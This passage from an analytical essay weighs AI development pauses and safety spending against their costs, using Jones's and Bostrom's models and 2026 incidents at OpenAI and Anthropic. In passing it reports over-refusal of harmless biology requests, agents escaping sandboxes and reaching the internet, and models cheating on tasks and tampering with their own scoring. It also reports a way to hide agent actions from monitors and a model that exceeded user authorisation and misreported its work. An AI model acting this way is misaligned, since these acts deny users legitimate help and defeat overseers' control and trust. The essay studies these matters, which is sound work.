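Discounting the future less gives future people more weight, which can lower or raise the tolerable risk depending on what AI provides. Jones considers a case where γ is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite but does not lengthen lives. Cutting the discount rate, before accounting for deaths, from 1 to −0.45 percent then lowers the tolerable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. (The rate can be negative because Jones subtracts the birth rate from it.) If AI also halves the death rate, the same cut raises the tolerable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer.

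The 91 percent figure partly reflects faster population growth, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. In another example, he fixes the number of births, and a planner who does not discount would accept a risk of up to 50 percent to double life expectancy.

Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of other galaxies by more than ten million years. If humanity could one day settle them, each year of delay would forgo an enormous number of possible lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so the lives lost in one year are a tiny part of the total.

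If the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of that future, or ten million years of delay. The argument doesn't depend on people settling other galaxies. Even if the future lasts only a million years, one percentage point is worth 10,000 years of delay.

The case for a long delay depends on the wait being almost perfectly safe. Suppose, as Carlsmith does, that other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance each year of ending humanity until a safe AI arrives. Reducing the risk from launching AI from 20 to 19 percent then justifies a delay of about 12 years, however long the future lasts, which is still longer than most proposed pauses.

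Many people also reject the premise that possible people count as much as actual ones, because someone who is never born misses nothing. In Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people now alive, the best waits are much shorter. Adding up well-being over everyone who might live can also favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, happier one, which philosophers call the *repugnant conclusion*. A planner can avoid this by maximising average well-being, but an average taken over the people alive at each date still counts future generations, because extinction would end the good years for everyone.

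### From tolerable risk to worthwhile delay

Jones's figures show when AI is better than no AI. The same equations can also be used to test whether delay is worthwhile, by comparing a launch now with a launch after a year of ordinary growth. The last column of the table shows how far a launch risk of 2 percent must fall during that year to make up for the wait.

In the first row, γ is assumed to be 2, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent without affecting lifespans, the death rate is 1 percent, and the discount rate after subtracting the birth rate is also 1 percent. Each of the other rows changes only the assumptions listed in it.

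| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking, compared with never using AI | Fall from a 2% risk that justifies a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.9% | 0.16 |
| Nearly logarithmic utility | 35% | 0.68 |
| AI halves the death rate | 29% | 0.62 |
| Nearly logarithmic utility, and AI halves the death rate | 57% | 1.08 |
| Discount rate of −0.45% | 2.4% | 0.05 |
| Discount rate of −0.45%, and AI halves the death rate | 91% | 0.50 |
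| Only people now alive count | 5.5% | 0.21 |
| Only people now alive count, and AI halves the death rate | 22% | 0.68 |

(The last two rows assume a birth rate of 1 percent.)

Two people can therefore agree that the launch risk is 2 percent and that a year of research would cut it to 1.6 percent, yet disagree about whether to delay. The delay is clearly worthwhile in the starting case, but not if AI would halve the death rate or if utility is nearly logarithmic.

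The sixth row shows why a high tolerable risk is a poor argument for haste. The planner in that row would accept a 91 percent risk rather than never use AI, yet would wait a year to lower a 2 percent risk to 1.5 percent, because a year's delay loses very little of what this planner values, while never using AI loses nearly all of it.

Leaving out future people changes the required fall only slightly, because discounting already removes most of their weight. Whether to count them matters far more to a planner who does not discount, as in *Astronomical Waste*. According to the extension, the US and UK governments use discount rates of roughly 2 to 4 percent. Such rates usually allow for people being richer in the future, which these models already do through curvature, so using them here would partly double-count that effect. But a rate near zero puts enormous weight on distant centuries that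 nobody can predict.

High curvature can also weaken the case for delay. The extension considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk of running an AI from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The AI produces 30 percent growth, and the planner can switch it off at any time. The pause reduces welfare in most cases. It helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. By Jones's formula, a planner with logarithmic utility would run this AI for 80 years and face a 55 percent chance of extinction, so even a small cut in the yearly risk is valuable. If γ is 2, the planner runs it for about five years at a total risk of 5 percent, so a pause can remove much less risk. If nobody could switch the AI off after a few years, the cautious planner would gain more from a pause, as in the table.

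### How much money safety is worth

A planner can also pay for safety without delaying AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks what share of its income society should spend to make AI less dangerous.

His first answer uses the *value of a statistical life*, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. US government agencies put it at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income every year, provided the spending works. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP and the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent. He does not claim that 4 percent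 was the right amount.

His model adds the effect of spending. If society spends x, the risk of extinction is

δ(x) = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × exp(−ax)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and a measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent. The danger comes after ten years, and future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which cuts the risk to 0.67 percent.

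| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5 |

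Jones then tries ten million combinations of these inputs, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion in the United States, is best in 65 percent of them, and spending nothing is best in 33 percent. Counting the future people in the last row raises the 65 percent to 84 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the probability that such spending is justified.

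The best amount to spend is almost always either zero or substantial, because of the model's formula for risk. In the baseline, the first dollar spent yields expected life worth about $4.20, and the return on further spending declines slowly. If spending were less than a quarter as effective, even the first dollar would return less than it cost, so the best amount would be zero. It would also be zero if the initial risk were below about 0.24 percent, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk.

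Real safety research probably doesn't follow such a neat pattern. A few cheap projects could remove a lot of danger even if the next hundred billion dollars achieved little. Some spending would then be right even in cases where the optimal amount in Jones's model is zero, and 15.8 percent would be far too high. The value of life in the calculation is based on years of evidence about wages and safety equipment, but the effectiveness of spending is a guess, for the same reason that nobody can say how much a month of delay would improve safety.

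In his August 2025 slides, Jones makes the more modest claim that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. This is easier to accept than the baseline result, but it still requires projects that can use the money well. People would also have to pay for protection that others share, whereas in the model everyone who benefits also contributes.

The calculation supports a safety cost more directly than it supports a delay, because Jones takes the arrival and benefits of AI as given.

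## What safety measures and delays have cost in practice

Jones had to guess how effective safety spending would be, but developers have measured some of the costs of safety measures. The most precise measurements are for the filters that stop a chatbot from helping people make dangerous weapons.

### Safety filters and monitoring

A filter of this kind, called a *classifier*, scans a conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. The developer pays for the extra computing power, and users have some harmless requests blocked by mistake. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic measured both effects for classifiers that blocked dangerous chemistry questions. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. In 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more conversations.

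A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a cheaper design, in which a very small program checks every exchange and passes some to a larger classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that the first check adds 1 percent to computing costs and passes one exchange in 20 to a classifier that would add 24 percent if it read everything. The total increase is then 1 + 24/20 = 2.2 percent. These numbers are hypothetical because the paper compares the design's computing costs with those of an earlier filter, not an unfiltered model. The new system refused 0.05 percent of real users' requests.

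An average over all users can hide a large loss to a few. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Anthropic models responded to toxic and harmless biological sequences.

| Model | Toxic sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

If one request in a thousand were a harmless sequence like these, Sonnet 5's mistakes would raise its average refusal rate by less than 0.04 percentage points, but biologists would find it useless for over a third of this work. Many of these mistakes look avoidable, since Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxic sequences but less than a fifth as many harmless ones. The refusals may come partly from how Anthropic trained the models as well as from filters, so we can't add them to the losses classifiers cause.

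Monitoring AI agents also takes a lot of computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Simple detectors run constantly and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI did not publish what share of its total computing power the monitored activity uses. If that share were 30 percent, monitoring would use another 6 percent.

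Figures for a developer's whole safety effort are even harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its team for controlling highly advanced AI, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that much. Staff numbers are also hard to interpret, because moving 100 engineers to safety is a much larger sacrifice for a company with 500 engineers than for one with 5,000, and the number alone doesn't show what those engineers would otherwise have built.

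### The pauses of 2026

The two companies stopped different parts of their work, mostly for days or weeks. Several pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results on practice tasks.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks | About a month from April | Over |
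| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Over |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks after its July disclosures | Mostly over by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Over since 1 October |
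| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed period | Cancelled in September |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Continuing on 30 November |
| Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | No reported end date | Continuing on 30 November |

OpenAI's summer pause began on 20 July, when it shut down a service used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Its engineers then isolated risky work from the internet, attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and extended monitoring to activity they had not watched before.

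Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. Some work, however, stopped for much longer than two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted its largest run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. OpenAI also says the security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no amount.

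A few weeks later, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. During this pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before resuming training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The September escape shows that the summer's work had not removed all of the danger. That work may still have helped, since nobody knows what the agents would have done without it.

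Outsiders benefited too, because the agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web uses, and Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

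OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra instead of delaying it, so there is no delay to measure. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised or report its work accurately enough, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. How much users lose depends on how much better than existing models it would have been and how soon something replaces it.

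### Anthropic's earlier start

Anthropic's largest reassignment of staff began in April, before the incidents of July. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

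During the same spring, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month because reviewers could no longer check new ones fast enough. Some tasks rewarded cheating; for example, a model might earn full marks by fooling the scoring program. The company found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks and reinstated those only after fixing them.

Anthropic also tested the effects of such flaws by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, this model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

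This experiment is the best evidence that any of the pauses prevented harm, because it tests a cause directly. But the researchers chose only flawed tasks, while most tasks in Anthropic's normal training passed the review. The experiment therefore shows that enough bad tasks can make a model dangerous, but it doesn't show how much danger the month-long freeze removed.

In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues.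 Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help with AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei has suggested a much longer wait, 60 to 90 days, as a possible rule.

### Why revenue and benchmarks do not settle the matter

Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Other news may have caused the rise, and share prices don't reflect most of what customers and the public gain or lose, so the rise does not show that the delay did no harm.

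Revenue is no better as a measure. A company keeps selling its existing models during a pause, so its revenue can grow even if the pause is very costly. The cost is the difference from what would have happened without the pause, and some of it may appear only months later. Lost revenue can also overstate the cost to society, which loses almost nothing when customers switch to an equally good rival.

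The safety test results have a similar weakness. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises with a tempting way to cheat by attacking nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running lines of research, so we can't credit it to a two-week pause. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs are also hard to value without knowing how serious the problems were or how many remain.

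The reductions in risk that would justify a short delay are too small to measure. Under the break-even test, with a launch risk of 20 percent, a discount rate of 3 percent and only the gains from AI at stake, a six-week delay must lower the risk by 0.28 percentage points and a two-week delay by 0.09 points. These figures assume that a pause delays the benefits of AI by its full length. They are too high if a company can partly catch up or if rivals provide similar models in the meantime.

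A week of delay also postpones more progress than it used to. METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay postpones about as much of this progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

### What users would lose

Economists can measure some of the benefits that revenue leaves out, such as *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, an August 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). They asked American adults to choose between keeping these tools for a month and giving them up for a payment. The average user wanted about $98 to give them up. Multiplying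 that by 82 million users and 12 months gives roughly $97 billion for 2024.

This is the value of having generative AI at all, but a pause in training delays only the improvement from the next model. Losing every tool for six weeks would have cost these users about $11 billion. If the next model made the tools 10 percent more valuable, getting it six weeks late would have cost them about $1.1 billion. The loss would be smaller if only one company paused and its customers could use a rival's new model.

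The $97 billion understates the total benefits because it leaves out businesses, other countries and everything after 2024, including a large growth in use. It may also overstate consumers' gains, since people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and a student may value AI partly because classmates use it. Most importantly, the survey doesn't measure the benefits that the strongest arguments against delay depend on, such as cures that don't exist yet.

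### What drug regulation can teach

Medicine has a much longer history of delaying products to make them safer. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, the United States began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. Companies already had to show that a drug was safe, and regulators had kept thalidomide off the US market under those older rules.

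In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the size of the drug market before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the change. His model predicted that the number would stay near its old level of about 40 a year, but it fell to about 16. He then used demand for new drugs to estimate what patients had lost.

Peltzman also looked for evidence that the new rules had reduced waste on useless drugs. If such drugs had been common before 1962, prescriptions for them should have fallen as doctors learned that they didn't work, and the rules should have prevented much of this waste. He found little sign of either. He concluded that, overall, the rules cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drugs.

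Peltzman's prediction is the weak point of his method, because companies may have been running out of easy discoveries, or thalidomide may have made them more cautious whatever the law required. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tested this in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were less strict. Research became less productive in both countries, but more so in the United States. This suggests that the 1962 rules caused part of the fall, but less of it than Peltzman estimated.

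A later law made approval faster. From 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return agreed to meet review deadlines. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, 2008) used drug sales to estimate the value of getting drugs sooner. They estimated that patients and companies together gained $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they examined drugs that companies had submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, they found that patients lost no more than 56,000 years of life to these drugs.

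The gains were at least 2.5 times the losses, but the two estimates rest on different evidence. The study calculated the gains by converting money into years of life at $100,000 each, not by counting patients who lived longer, so its estimate of the gains depends on the assumption that sales reflect what drugs are worth.

Besides lowering a standard, the 1992 law replaced some of the delay with spending on safety, since companies paid for more reviewers and waited less. A government could do the same for AI by paying for more evaluators, if they knew what to test for. Drug reviewers can examine trials with thousands of patients, but AI evaluators have no comparable evidence on how a much more capable system would behave.

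The comparison with drugs is weakest for catastrophic risks. A bad drug harms mainly the people who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it when the harm becomes clear, so Philipson and colleagues could put an upper limit on the losses. Even with their least favourable figures, faster approval gained 84,000 years of life. If people have about 40 years left on average, extinction would destroy about 330 billion years of life. A one-in-four-million chance of extinction would therefore carry an expected loss about as large as that gain.

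Software that reads X-rays is much closer to a drug. Its mistakes affect the patients whose scans it reads, and a hospital can stop using it, so the drug studies are a reasonable warning against delaying such products too long. They provide very little evidence about delaying a model that can attack other people's computers, or one whose weights anyone can copy.
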